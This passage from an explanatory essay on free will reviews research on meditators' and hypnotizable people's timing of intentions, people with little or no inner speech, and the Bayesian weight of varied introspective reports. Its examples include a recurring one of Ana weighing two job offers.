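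Mindfulness meditation should have the opposite effect, because it trains people to notice their mental states, including intentions. Dienes and colleagues suggest that this gives meditators finer categories for recognizing an intention while it is still forming. Suppose an intention grows steadily over the last 300 milliseconds before a movement. Someone who can recognize it at half strength becomes aware of it 150 milliseconds before moving, while someone who recognizes it only at three-quarters strength becomes aware of it 75 milliseconds before, even if their intentions and movements are exactly alike. The theory therefore predicts early W times for meditators and late ones for highly hypnotizable people.

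### Early and late W times

Lush, Naish and Dienes (2016), in *Metacognition of intentions in mindfulness and hypnosis*, found that meditators reported an earlier time of intention than non-meditators, and that highly hypnotizable people reported a later time than less hypnotizable people. Participants lifted a finger and reported when they became aware of intending to move (their W time), as in Libet's experiment, but the researchers did not record brain activity.

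According to ScienceAlert, 57 people took part, 11 of whom meditated regularly. On average, the meditators placed their intention 149 milliseconds before the movement and the non-meditators 68 milliseconds before. Science and Nonduality's *Meditation, Hypnosis, and Free Will* reports that the highly hypnotizable group placed it 23 milliseconds after the movement. HuffPost gives the number of non-meditators as 36, not 46, which would fit if the other ten were the highly hypnotizable group.

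Dienes and colleagues published an earlier analysis, with different numbers of people, that shows all four groups separately. The non-meditators came from a database of people who had taken a standard test of hypnotizability. The meditators, who had practiced for ten years on average, came from Buddhist centers in Brighton.

| Group | People | Average W time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced meditators | 15 | 66 ms before movement | 12 ms |
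| Low hypnotizability | 21 | 25 ms before | 25 ms |
| Medium hypnotizability | 21 | 5 ms after | 23 ms |
| High hypnotizability | 7 | 119 ms after | 22 ms |

The groups come in the same order in both analyses, but the published times are 80 to 100 milliseconds earlier for the meditators and the highly hypnotizable people. That shift is as large as the published difference between meditators and non-meditators, so the order is more reliable than any single figure. Even the order is partly uncertain, because the 41-millisecond difference between the meditators and the least hypnotizable people in the earlier analysis was not statistically significant.

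The finding about hypnotizability is the better supported of the two. Lush and colleagues replicated it in two further studies, where they also found that people with a more mindful disposition reported earlier intentions. This last result is a correlation across people in general, not a second comparison with experienced meditators.

The meditators' W times also varied much less than the others' did. In the earlier analysis, their standard deviation was 46 milliseconds, compared with 113 for the least hypnotizable people. Among the meditators with more than ten years' experience it was only 10, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it involves only about half of a group of 15.

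Science and Nonduality subtracts the published W times from the 550 milliseconds at which Libet's readiness potential began, and concludes that meditators become aware of their decisions 401 milliseconds after the brain starts them, compared with 482 for non-meditators. But nobody measured when the potential began in these participants, and if the accumulator model is right, its start is not a decision. To find out whether meditators notice more of what their brains are doing, researchers would have to record both the readiness potential and W times in the same people.

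### The readiness potentials of meditators

Jo, Hinterberger and colleagues in Freiburg gave meditators and non-meditators two versions of Libet's task with a button (*Do meditators have higher awareness of their intentions to act?*, 2015). In the second version, participants were to attend to the inner process of deciding to press it.

The meditators' readiness potentials were consistent across the two tasks, and their W times correlated with how steeply the early part of the potential rose. By contrast, the non-meditators' early brain activity changed when they looked inward. For people without practice, attending to a decision may therefore alter the process they are trying to observe, which is a problem for any argument that relies on readers introspecting once and reporting what they find.

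Jo and colleagues conclude that meditators have better access to slow fluctuations in the brain's electrical activity. This agrees with the Sussex theory and provides a kind of evidence that the Sussex study could not, because it links the reports to brain activity. But a correlation can appear in one group and not in another by chance, especially when the groups are small.

The two laboratories disagree about W time. In *Neurophenomenology in Action*, a 2024 paper from the Freiburg group, Schmidt, Bauer and Trautwein state that the meditators in the 2015 study did not report earlier intentions than the controls. The choice of controls may be one reason for the disagreement. HuffPost describes the Sussex non-meditators as undergraduates, who had probably lived very different lives from people with years of Buddhist practice. The Freiburg group may usually have matched its controls more closely.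 In a related experiment, reported in *The readiness potential reflects intentional binding*, it compared 20 meditators with 20 controls of similar age, gender and education.

The disagreement extends to intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. The Freiburg project report, *Libet revisited*, found no difference between meditators and controls. Lush, Parkinson and Dienes (2016), in *Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators*, tested eight meditators and eight controls matched for age and gender. Each pressed a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. Compared with how they timed each event on its own, the meditators perceived the interval as 169 milliseconds shorter and the controls as 72 milliseconds shorter. Lush and colleagues calculate that the Freiburg result was too imprecise to count as evidence of no difference. They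 are right that failing to find a difference can mean very little, but their own sample of 16 is also small.

Lush and colleagues interpret the larger compression as a sign of greater awareness of intentions. If so, better awareness of their own minds made people worse at judging when a sound occurred. An unusual report about time, such as an early W time, is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

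### Noticing earlier or answering differently

The simplest explanation of the Sussex results is that some people detect their intentions earlier than others. But the groups may also have had the same awareness at the same moment and reported it differently because of what they expected or had learned, a possibility Dienes and colleagues mention. The meditators may have picked up a theory about the timing of intentions from their tradition, and it may have influenced what they experienced. People taught that an intention comes before every act might well look for it earlier on the clock. A shared theory would also explain why the most experienced meditators agreed so closely.

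Expectation is an even more natural explanation for highly hypnotizable people, because by definition their experience changes most in response to suggestion. This also happens outside hypnosis. In samples of 156, 404 and 353 people, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) linked the same trait to other unusual experiences, such as feeling that a rubber hand is one's own, in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*. It is less clear what in a clock task would suggest that intentions come late, but *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (2022) reports that even the clock's speed and number of markers change W time.

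One way to decide between the explanations is to have the same people time their movements as well as their intentions. If highly hypnotizable people date both late, the delay is not specific to awareness of intention. In a study that Dienes and colleagues describe, highly hypnotizable people dated a voluntary finger movement 56 milliseconds too late on average, and people of low hypnotizability, whom the researchers had asked to fake being hypnotizable, dated it 29 milliseconds too early. Meditators dated it 5 milliseconds late. These differences were not significant, but the data were too imprecise to rule them out. If they are real, half or more of the delay in the hypnotizable group's W times could come from misjudging when the finger moved. This would not explain the meditators' early W times, since they did not date the movement early.

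Researchers could also change what people expect by telling half of each group that intentions usually come well before a movement and the other half that the two are almost simultaneous. If W times followed the instructions and the gap between the groups disappeared, expectation would be the better explanation. If the gap stayed the same under both instructions, that would favor detection.

Training non-meditators would show whether meditation causes the difference or whether people who already notice their intentions are drawn to it. The comparison group would need a course that led them to expect as much improvement as the meditators. The Sussex laboratory has tried this approach, measuring hypnotic response. In *Effects of a short-term mindfulness intervention on hypnotisability and mental health*, participants learned to be mindful of their mental states or of the outside world, or stayed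 on a waiting list. Hypnotic response fell slightly more in those who attended to their mental states, as the theory predicts, but the result was about as probable if the training had no effect as if the theory were right. The researchers estimated that they would need about 3,000 people to detect an effect of the size they expected.

Nobody can check whether a W time is correct, but researchers can check whether people notice that a face they chose has been switched for another. Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin (2022), in *Reducing Choice-Blindness?*, repeated this choice blindness experiment online. Experienced meditators were more likely than people without meditation experience to notice at least one switch. This is evidence that meditators notice more, and don't just describe their experience differently. But remembering which face one chose is a different skill from sensing an intention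 to move, and meditators may also be more willing to report a switch.

### Interviews in the middle of the experiment

Schmidt and colleagues want to connect reports to brain activity more directly by asking people in detail about single moments. They developed this approach with Tilmann Borghardt, a former lama who has meditated for more than 40 years. He performed Libet's task repeatedly in their laboratory, and described watching for an impulse to move, taking it up, and then letting the movement happen. He did not regard the appearance of the impulse as his own doing, but he did regard the movement as his own, and spoke of "giving full permission to the organism to follow that first inner impulse".

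Borghardt's report fits Harris's claim that impulses simply appear, but not his claim that nobody is there to do anything with them. Borghardt is one person, and he helped develop the theory that his reports support, so his testimony cannot settle the question.

The group theorizes that slow electrical fluctuations in the brain make an urge to move more likely when they are negative, without determining that a movement will follow. In their proposed protocol, a meditator performs Libet's task while a computer analyzes the brain recording in real time. The computer stops the task when the slow activity before a button press has been clearly negative or clearly positive. An interviewer then immediately helps the participant relive the last few seconds, using open questions and repeating the participant's own words. Each participant gives two interviews, one after negative activity and one after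 positive activity, and neither the participant nor the interviewer knows which is which. Raters who also don't know sort the interviews by what the participants describe, and the researchers check whether the sorting matches the recordings. They expect participants to describe a stronger urge and a more immediate decision after negative activity.

Suppose the raters assigned the two interviews correctly for ten of 12 meditators. Raters who were guessing would do at least that well less than 2% of the time. Shared beliefs about meditation would be unlikely to produce such a match, because no one in the room would know the right answer. Schmidt and colleagues also look for signs within an interview that the person is not making things up, such as surprise at a sudden memory. These signs are less reassuring, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave specific, emotional explanations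 for choices they had never made.

A match would show that people can sense something about the state of their brains before they act, but not that they judge its timing correctly. Without non-meditators for comparison, it also would not show that meditators sense more than other people do.

### Earlier awareness and freer action

At a researcher's request, everyone in the Sussex study lifted a finger at a moment of their own choosing. The highly hypnotizable people did this as voluntarily as the meditators, although on average they dated their intention to after the finger had moved. If W time measured freedom, they would have been less free than the meditators at the same task, and nothing else they did suggests that they were.

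Meditators timed their intentions at 149 milliseconds before a movement, and non-meditators at 68. If the point of no return comes about 200 milliseconds before a movement, both groups noticed their intentions too late to stop. This weakens the best argument for a connection, which is that someone who notices an intention early has time to stop it.

Hypnosis could also reduce freedom by weakening a person's control over her movements. If the rival to the cold control theory is right, this happens to the woman whose arm floats upward, and it would be unfair to blame her for knocking over a glass. If Dienes is right, she moved the arm intentionally and is sincere but mistaken when she denies it. Her responsibility then depends partly on whether she would have stopped if she had seen the glass. In either case, her responsibility depends on how the movement came about, and the moment she became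 aware of it is at most a clue to that.

Schmidt and colleagues make the broader claim that meditation improves self-regulation and allows more deliberate decisions. This may be true of slower decisions. If Ana notices herself getting angry while she writes to her brother, she has several minutes to delete the message. She could be good at this and still be a poor judge of when she first intended to lift a finger.

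## People who report little or no inner speech

Ana thought about her two job offers all week, and it is natural to picture her silently telling herself, "Five thousand dollars is a lot," and then, "But I promised." In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates similarly describes thought as the soul's silent conversation with itself. Psychologists call this inner speech, and some have written that everyone has it and that it enables self-control.

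Some people say that they have little or no inner speech. If deliberating is talking to oneself, these people do not deliberate, and if free will requires deliberation, they do not have free will. One could also argue that if they manage perfectly well without inner speech, perhaps it makes no difference in people who have it. Both arguments depend on whether there really are such people, and on what they can and cannot do.

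### Four tasks for high and low scorers

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether differences in inner speech affect performance. They started with 1,037 people who had already completed a questionnaire for other research, rating statements such as one about thinking through problems "in the form of a conversation with myself". They then invited people with high and low scores to take part in an experiment. The final groups, of 47 high scorers and 46 low scorers, were similar in age, gender and education. Everyone did four tasks:

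- **Memory.** Five words appeared one after another, and participants then typed them in order. Some sets had words that sound alike, such as "bought", "taut" and "wart". Others had words that only look alike, such as "cough" and "dough".
- **Rhyme.** Participants saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and had five seconds to judge whether the names rhymed. Some names rhymed despite their different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door".
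- **Task switching.** Participants saw a series of numbers and alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3. Sometimes a color or symbol told them which to do, and sometimes they had to remember what they had just done.
- **Comparing shapes.** Participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People are slower to tell two cats apart than a cat and a dog, perhaps because the two cats share a name. If so, the delay might be smaller in people with less inner speech.

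| Measure | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the right position (of 5), neither sounding nor looking alike | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| The same, words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| The same, words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling | 84% | 78% |
| Correct when switching tasks without a cue | 95% | 93% |
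| Time per problem when switching without a cue | 2.68 s | 2.71 s |

People with lower scores remembered fewer words and made more mistakes judging rhymes. They also took about a tenth of a second longer on average to judge them, and some summaries describe them as slower, but Nedergaard and Lupyan's statistical analysis found no effect of inner speech on speed.

Talking aloud seemed to make up for the difference. Roughly a quarter of the participants said they had spoken during the memory task, and almost half had named the pictures aloud in the rhyme task, with similar proportions in both groups. Among these people, low scorers did about as well as high scorers. This suggests that speech helps whether silent or aloud, but the numbers are small, and the researchers urge caution about such results.

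The groups did not differ reliably in task switching or in comparing shapes. In a press release from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard suggests that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped their index finger for one operation and their middle finger for the other. However, the experiment was only large enough to be likely to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller disadvantage among low scorers.

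People with less inner speech do worse at tasks that involve remembering the sounds of words, which is evidence against the idea that inner speech does nothing. The results don't prove that inner speech causes the difference, since another trait, such as conscientiousness, might explain both the low inner speech scores and the worse performance. But careless people would probably have done worse at all four tasks, and the low scorers did not.

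### Little inner speech or none at all

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts the task results as an original contribution but argues that they provide no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether. The psychologist Charles Fernyhough had already raised a similar objection in Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, pointing out that the low inner-speech group was only the bottom fifth on one scale, which is "by no means an absence of inner speech".

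The way participants were selected supports this objection. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers invited people as low scorers if they averaged 3.5 or less, so someone who agreed, on balance, with statements about talking to herself could count as a low scorer. Nedergaard and Lupyan themselves report that many people in the low group had some inner speech. Lupyan wants to recruit people with extremely low scores to find out whether anyone has no inner speech.

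Even a score of 1 would leave doubt, because the questionnaire cannot distinguish people who produce little inner speech from people who produce it without noticing. According to Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, people who report no inner speech might also mistake it for something else, such as mental images. Researchers need a better way of asking than a questionnaire to find out which explanation is right.

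### A beep at a random moment

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent about five decades developing such a method, which he calls descriptive experience sampling. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, describe how it works:

1. A participant carries a beeper as she goes about her day. It sounds at random, so she can't prepare. A journalist who tried the method for Prospect wrote that the next beep could come in one minute or in 59.
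2. When she hears it, she attends to whatever was in her experience just before the beep and immediately makes notes.
3. She collects about six of these moments in a day. Within 24 hours, the investigators interview her about each one, helping her to separate what she experienced from what she assumes she must have experienced.
4. She repeats the process on several more days, usually between three and eight, and gets better at describing her experience.

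The random timing helps with a problem that philosophers compare to the light in a refrigerator. The light is on whenever we open the door, so we might think it is always on. Similarly, a person who checks whether she is talking to herself may start doing so in order to check. Harris's city exercise has the same problem.

In a typical first interview, a participant begins by describing her experience as "saying to myself that" something was the case. When the interviewer asks what this was like, she changes it to "thinking that", and by the end she admits that she doesn't know. Hurlburt and colleagues write that nearly all participants have a conversation like this on the first day, about whatever words they first used. They think that without further training, this participant would probably have reported inner speech on a questionnaire, and that this is one reason questionnaires exaggerate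 how common it is.

People can also be wrong about their experience of familiar activities. Geurts (2023), in *Why folk-psychology is not about the mind*, cites two sampling studies of reading in which most reports did not describe silently speaking the text, contrary to what people expected. People also tend to assume that others are like themselves. In Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, those who reported more inner speech gave higher estimates of how many people think in the form of a conversation.

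### How often people talk to themselves

Beeper studies suggest that inner speech is less constant than the neuroscientist Bernard Baars claimed when he wrote that human beings talk to themselves at every moment of the waking day. In a 2008 study, Heavey and Hurlburt selected 30 students to represent a varied group of 407 and used a beeper to sample about ten moments from each. Inner speech occurred in 26% of the moments overall. One student had it in 75% of samples, and five had none. In another study, six of 21 people had none. At the other extreme, a woman whom Hurlburt calls Fayth was talking to herself at 17 of 18 beeps.

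A person with no inner speech in ten samples may still have some at other times. Suppose she talks to herself in 10% of her waking moments. The chance of finding no inner speech in ten samples is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with the usual 95% confidence, she would need 59 samples in a row without inner speech, which would take about ten days at six samples a day.

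Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, distinguishes people who are completely anendophasic from those who are "mostly anendophasic", and says it might be impossible to tell them apart in practice. He thinks people who are at least mostly anendophasic exist and are probably not rare. So he disagrees with the more sceptical reading of Lind's commentary, but he also thinks that Nedergaard and Lupyan used the wrong kind of evidence. They showed that questionnaire scores are related to performance on other tests, which is a matter of validity. Whether someone experiences inner speech is a matter of what Hurlburt calls fidelity, which is how faithfully a description matches her experience.

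His own method also has critics. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who took part in it as both an interviewer and a participant, thinks we should be wary of anything in the reports beyond very general descriptions, because interviewers may influence what people say and memory may fail even within seconds. Geurts replies that if interviewers' assumptions shaped the reports, we would expect the reports to lean in one direction, but they vary enormously. This reply gives us good reason to believe that people differ in how much they talk to themselves, but less reason to trust every description of a single moment.

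### Thinking without words or pictures

Besides inner speech, the most common kinds of experience that Hurlburt and colleagues find are mental images, feelings, attention to sensations, and "unsymbolized thinking", the experience of a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) report that it occurs in roughly a quarter of waking moments, but acknowledge that many people, including consciousness researchers, believe it is impossible.

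In one of their examples, Charlene is planning a statistics lecture and choosing between census data and the made-up data she used last semester. The census data are more realistic but might take too long to explain. When the beep sounds, she is weighing these two considerations, but she does not experience the words "census" or "too long", and she does not see any columns of figures.

Another participant, Evelyn, was watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than her cable company. The interviewer asked whether she had thought this in words, in pictures or without words. Evelyn looked helpless and said she was "just thinking about it". She described the thought in four or five slightly different ways, always with the same meaning. Hurlburt and Akhter say that people who report inner speech soon become confident about their exact words.

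Evelyn's reaction suggests that she was not telling the interviewer what she thought was a sensible answer. But the interviewer had mentioned thinking without words before Evelyn adopted the idea, and someone who forgets the exact words of a thought might also report only its meaning. Hurlburt and Akhter claim only that people have such experiences, and take no position on whether words are present outside awareness or what processes produce the thought.

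### Weighing the promise without words

Suppose that Ana has no inner speech. During the week she pictures her father alone in his kitchen, or has a wordless sense, like Charlene's, that $5,000 a year is worth more to her than keeping her promise. On Friday she accepts the company's offer, though she would have turned it down at $57,000. An Ana with inner speech would have made the same choices for the same reasons. If control is responsiveness to reasons, the two have equal control, and neither has a better excuse to offer her brother.

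Talking to oneself doesn't guarantee control, either. The woman with a compulsion to leave town could argue with herself all week and still go. Hurlburt and colleagues also describe a student, Belinda, who was silently saying "Let's go to Burger King" while waiting to speak. She then suggested KFC, with no sense of having changed her mind. This fits Carruthers's view that a sentence in the head is never itself a decision, which would mean that people without inner speech aren't missing any decisions.

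The mistake in the first argument is therefore to equate deliberating with talking to oneself. Geurts's thesis offers a reason to think that ordinary language does not equate them. People whose inner experiences differ widely use words such as "think" equally well, so these words probably do not refer to a particular kind of experience. When Ana tells her brother that she thought about it all week, he can understand her, and ask whether she thought about their father, without knowing whether she thought in words.

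One could object that weighing reasons without words or images is not conscious deliberation. If Hurlburt and Akhter are right about unsymbolized thinking, the objection fails, because Charlene is directly aware of the considerations she is weighing. If they are wrong, she may have missed some faint words or images, or her weighing may have been unconscious. Her choice could still depend on the reasons she gives, and we could test this by finding a way to explain the census data in two minutes and seeing whether she then chose them. But a philosopher who thinks responsibility requires conscious deliberation would want to know which description is correct, and beeper sampling cannot show that.

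### Inner speech and self-control

Some evidence suggests that inner speech gives people more control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), it helps people plan, switch between tasks and hold back impulsive responses, though it is not essential to any of these. Nedergaard and two colleagues found that interfering with people's inner voice harmed their performance on endurance tasks, where they had to keep going when they would rather stop. Stroke patients who have lost their inner voice report problems with judgment, planning and self-control, according to Mount Royal University, which says we would expect similar problems in anyone who really had no inner speech.

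However, losing inner speech is different from never having relied on it. A stroke takes it away suddenly, often after decades of use, and may damage other abilities at the same time. In earlier experiments, people switching between addition and subtraction did worse when they had to keep their speech busy with something else, unless a cue told them which operation to use. Nedergaard and Lupyan's low scorers did about as well as high scorers even without a cue. Both results make sense if most people remind themselves in words while others learn to do it with their fingers.

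The philosopher Wade Munroe argues that some reasoning needs inner speech. When Ana works out what the move is worth, she subtracts $4,000 in living costs from $61,000 and has to remember $57,000 while she compares it with the hospital's $52,000. On the model of memory that Munroe uses, she can store only something sensory, such as the sound of "fifty-seven", and then has to interpret it again, so her reasoning would need inner speech. But a mental picture of the number is sensory too, and she could also say it aloud or write it on the back of the envelope. Munroe's argument may show that a person needs some way of holding on to intermediate results, but it does not show that this has to be verbal.

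Rehearsing conversations is a more plausible advantage. People with less inner speech told Nedergaard and Lupyan that they practiced future conversations or revised past ones much less often. If Ana silently tries out her explanation on her brother, she may imagine him asking who will drive their father to the hospital at night, and realize that she hasn't thought about it. A person who doesn't rehearse might overlook a reason that would have changed her decision. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not test whether this happens, and Ana might think of the same question by picturing her father's house at two in the morning. If people with less inner speech do overlook reasons in this way, they would have somewhat less control over some decisions, as people with poor memories do.

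In ongoing work, Nedergaard and Lupyan have found that people who report more inner speech have more trouble stopping it. If Ana lies awake on Thursday going over the same argument with her brother again and again, she may accept the company's offer on Friday just to stop thinking about it.

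## How much evidence variation in inner experience provides

People give different accounts of their inner lives. Some talk to themselves for much of the day and others hardly ever. Meditators give earlier times for their intentions than highly hypnotizable people do, and surveys conflict on whether deciding feels incompatible with determinism. A skeptic about free will could argue that if it were real, we would all notice the same thing when we used it, while a believer could argue that people who observe their decisions more closely have more control over them. How strong either argument is depends on which question it is meant to answer.

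### Three separate questions

Determinism is a claim about the whole world, and variation in inner experience does not show whether it is true. In a deterministic world, people with different brains and different pasts will have different experiences, just as they will have different heights. One person's experience will also vary over time. If Ana thinks about the hospital in words on Monday and in pictures on Thursday, events in between, such as a bad night's sleep or a conversation with her father, could explain the change. A world with real chance in it would contain these differences too.

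Whether free will is compatible with determinism depends on what free will requires, so reports of what people feel cannot settle the question directly, though they might bear on it indirectly. As Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono explain, a theory of free will has to respect the ordinary idea of it, and people probably acquire that idea partly from deliberating. If everyone felt a kind of freedom that determinism rules out, this would be some reason to think that the ordinary idea is incompatibilist. Variation in what people feel weakens that reason but does not support compatibilism. People might also get the idea mainly from other sources, such as disputes about blame. Ana and her brother can argue about whether she should have stayed without comparing what it feels like to decide.

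Variation in inner experience is more promising as evidence about whether a particular person has the capacities that free will requires, because people differ in how well they recognize reasons and act on them. A difference in experience could be a sign of a difference in capacity, as slurred speech can be a sign of drunkenness. But someone would first have to show that the two differences occur together.

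### Why the Bayes factor is close to 1

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival. To update a belief, we express it as odds and multiply the odds by the factor. The percentages in the examples below are invented.

Suppose Ana's brother thinks it is 50% likely that people have free will, or odds of 1 to 1. He then learns that reports of inner experience vary widely. He estimates that the chance of finding this was 99% if people have free will and 90% if nobody does. The Bayes factor is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1. His odds become 1.1 to 1, so his new probability is 1.1 divided by 2.1, or about 52%.

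It would be hard to justify estimates much further apart. A compatibilist expects variation because people can respond to the same reasons in words, in pictures or with neither. A libertarian expects it because an undetermined choice could follow any kind of thinking, and a sceptic expects it because different causes produce different minds. It is not clear which of the two estimates should be higher. If the brother swapped them, he would end up at about 48%.

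Variation can be stronger evidence against a narrower hypothesis. Campbell seems to have thought that we have free will and that anyone who looks inward will observe it. Widespread disagreement would be surprising if both claims were true, so the brother might give it a probability of 20% on Campbell's hypothesis and 90% if nobody has free will. The Bayes factor is then about 0.22, and if the brother's confidence in Campbell's hypothesis started at 50%, it falls to 18%. But he can still believe in free will that some people fail to notice, or that nobody can detect by introspection.

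### A hundred people who say the same thing

Weak evidence can become strong if there is enough of it. Suppose 99% of people would say their decisions feel up to them if people have free will, and 90% would say so if nobody does. One such report again has a Bayes factor of 1.1. If the reports are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, so a hundred of them would have a combined factor of 1.1 to the hundredth power, or about 13,800. This would raise the probability that people have free will from 50% to over 99.99%.

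People's answers are independent here if, once we know whether people have free will, learning one person's answer gives us no further evidence about another's. Real reports don't meet this condition. People learn from one another how to describe decisions, with phrases like "it's up to you", and they grow up with similar stories about blame and temptation. If there is some chance that these shared influences make all hundred people say "yes" whether or not they have free will, then their agreement has a possible explanation that works equally well under both hypotheses.

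If that chance is 10%, the probability of a hundred "yes" answers is about 0.43 if people have free will (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.10 if nobody does (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰⁰). The Bayes factor drops from 13,800 to 4.3. The table shows the result for other values.

| Chance that shared influences produce every "yes" | Bayes factor for 100 "yes" answers | Belief in free will, starting from 50% |
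|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13,800 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 37 | 97% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 58% |

Asking more people would not strengthen the evidence. With a 10% chance of shared influences, a thousand unanimous answers would have a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, because so much agreement would be very unlikely without a common cause.

Real answers are not unanimous, either. In the surveys by Deery and colleagues, a little over 91% of participants said that both options felt open to them. On the invented figures, a "no" is ten times more probable if nobody has free will, so one "no" cancels about 24 "yes" answers. With 91 independent "yes" answers and nine "no" answers, the odds would be about 170,000 to 1 against free will. With 91% and 83% in place of 99% and 90%, the same answers would favor free will by about 14 to 1. To find out which figures are right, we would need to survey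 people we already knew had free will and people we knew did not.

### Different experiences and the influence of belief

Honma and colleagues describe four problems with using reports of what deliberating is like to support a theory of free will. People's experiences may differ, their beliefs may influence those experiences, their descriptions may be unreliable, and deliberation may be less relevant to free will than it seems.

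The problem of heterogeneity is that there may be no single experience of deliberation. Some people may feel that they could do otherwise, some that they are the source of what they do, and others both or neither. One person's experience may also change with the occasion. Ana might feel that she could take either job when she chooses between two, feel only that she is the source of her words when she snaps at her brother, and feel neither when she picks a seat on the train. The more experiences vary, the vaguer a statement has to be to fit all of them. "People often feel some sort of freedom when they deliberate" may well be true, but it is consistent with every theory of free will.

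The second problem is that a person's philosophical beliefs may shape what she feels, which Honma and colleagues call cognitive penetration. They suggest this as a reason philosophers seem to disagree more than other people about what deliberating is like. If a libertarian feels undetermined because she believes in libertarianism, the feeling gives her no further reason for the belief. The Bayes factor is 1 if the belief would have produced the feeling whether or not it was true.

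They recommend studying people who have no theory of free will. This helps, but such people still have beliefs about the subject, and those beliefs may depend on odd things. Ent and Baumeister (2014), in *Embodied free will beliefs*, argue that the state of people's bodies affects how much they believe in free will. Jarrett (2014), in *People's belief in free will is lower when they need to urinate*, describes three online surveys behind this claim:

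- Compared with 35 healthy people, 23 people with panic disorder and 16 with epilepsy thought that people in general have less free will. They did not differ in how much free will they thought they had themselves.
- Among 81 people, those who felt a stronger need to urinate, a stronger desire for sex or more tiredness tended to report less belief in their own free will. Hunger made no such difference.
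- In a survey of 112 people, hunger did go with less belief in one's own free will, but only after the researchers left out people who were dieting. They suggested that dieters may take hunger as a sign that they are controlling themselves.

These are correlations. As Jarrett points out, people who believe less in free will may be more sensitive to their physical needs or more willing to admit to them, and mood or personality could affect both. The results also differ between surveys, since illnesses correlated with beliefs about free will in people generally, and passing needs with beliefs about one's own.

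Even if the effect is real, it does not concern determinism. The questionnaire asked about free will in the everyday sense of self-control, with statements such as "I actively choose what to do from the options I have". An exhausted person may be right that she has less self-control than usual. If Ana filled in the questionnaire at midnight on Thursday and again after a good night's sleep, her answers might differ because her capacities had changed a little, but that would not make determinism any more or less likely to be true.

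### How well people know their own experience

The third problem that Honma and colleagues describe is reliability. Most of us can tell coffee from apple juice, but only a professional taster can describe coffee's flavor in detail. Likewise, people may know that they are deliberating but be unable to tell whether they feel free in a way that conflicts with determinism. Some philosophers also think that experience contains only fairly simple features and so cannot have such complicated content. If they are right, nobody has ever felt that she could act differently under exactly the same conditions, and everyone who reports this is confabulating.

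People may also report what they thought while deliberating as if they had felt it, or draw a mistaken conclusion from what they felt. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that we notice that our beliefs, desires and intentions don't settle a choice, and then wrongly conclude that nothing does. Something we can't notice, such as an earlier state of the brain, may settle it.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, is much more pessimistic. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people don't know why they chose a particular pair of stockings. Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes even about their current experience, when they are calm and paying attention.

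One of his examples is vision. Most people he asks say they see a wide area clearly at once, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. A test he borrows from Dennett suggests otherwise. A person draws a playing card without looking at it, fixes her eyes on a point straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. She has to move it almost to the center before she can tell whether it is a jack or a queen, because the eye sees fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length. This shows only what people can see, not what their experience is like. But after practicing attending to areas they were not looking at directly, most of the people Schwitzgebel talked to decided they had been wrong about their experience too. He thinks people make this mistake because they move their eyes to whatever part of the scene they are asking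 themselves about, and so always find it clear.

Another example is a 2002 summer seminar for philosophers of mind, which spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond words, images and emotions. At the end, 17 participants voted that it does and eight that it doesn't. They were experts, and they disagreed about something that presumably went on in their own heads all week. Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so confident about their experience because nobody can show them that they are wrong.

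Schwitzgebel doubts that everyone in the seminar was right, with some people's thinking having this feel and other people's lacking it. Human feet vary, but they all have skin on the outside and bones in the same arrangement, and he thinks people who behave so similarly are unlikely to differ so deeply inside. He would find such differences more plausible if the reports matched differences in physiology or in performance on tests. By this standard, differences in inner speech are more credible than most, because people who reported less of it did worse on tests of verbal memory and rhyme.

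Other reports meet the standard less well. Moore (2016), in *The Experience of Reading*, asked people whether they hear an inner voice, see images or notice the words on the page when they read, and compared their answers with their results on tests that these experiences might be expected to affect. The answers varied widely. In two of the five experiments, none of the answers correlated significantly with the matching test, and in the last one, people who reported more visual imagery did worse at folding shapes in their heads. Moore concludes that people are confident in such reports whether or not they are accurate, and that broad features of experience, such as reading with an inner voice, may be unrelated to what people can do. The first experiment had only 57 participants and could have missed a weak connection. But if Moore is right, these differences are little evidence about a person's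 control, because they don't affect her abilities.

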